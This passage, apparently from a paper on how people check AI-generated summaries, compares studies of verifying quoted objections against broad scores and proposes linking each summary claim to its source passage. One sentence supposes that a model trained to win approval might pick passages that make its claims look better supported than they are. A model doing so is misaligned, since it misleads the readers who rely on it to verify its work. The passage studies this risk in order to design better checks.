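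The results above fit this distinction. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 83 per cent of specific reports about specific passages, whereas Dong and colleagues' experts caught 44 per cent of wrong scores for broad qualities such as pacing. The two percentages measure different things, and the experts had the harder job of rejecting a plausible verdict. Still, an objection that quotes the text, unlike a score, gives the reader something definite to check.

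An assistant could reduce the searching by showing the source passage behind every claim in a summary, including claims it has not flagged as wrong. Readers would then see the two wordings side by side, as with the linked claims in Shi and colleagues' tool. They would still have to read each pair, and a model trained to win approval might choose passages that make its claims look well supported. If the summary left out a side effect, the assistant would not show the passage about it, because there would be no claim to attach it to. To catch such omissions, the assistant would also have to start from the article's main points and show where each one appears in the summary.
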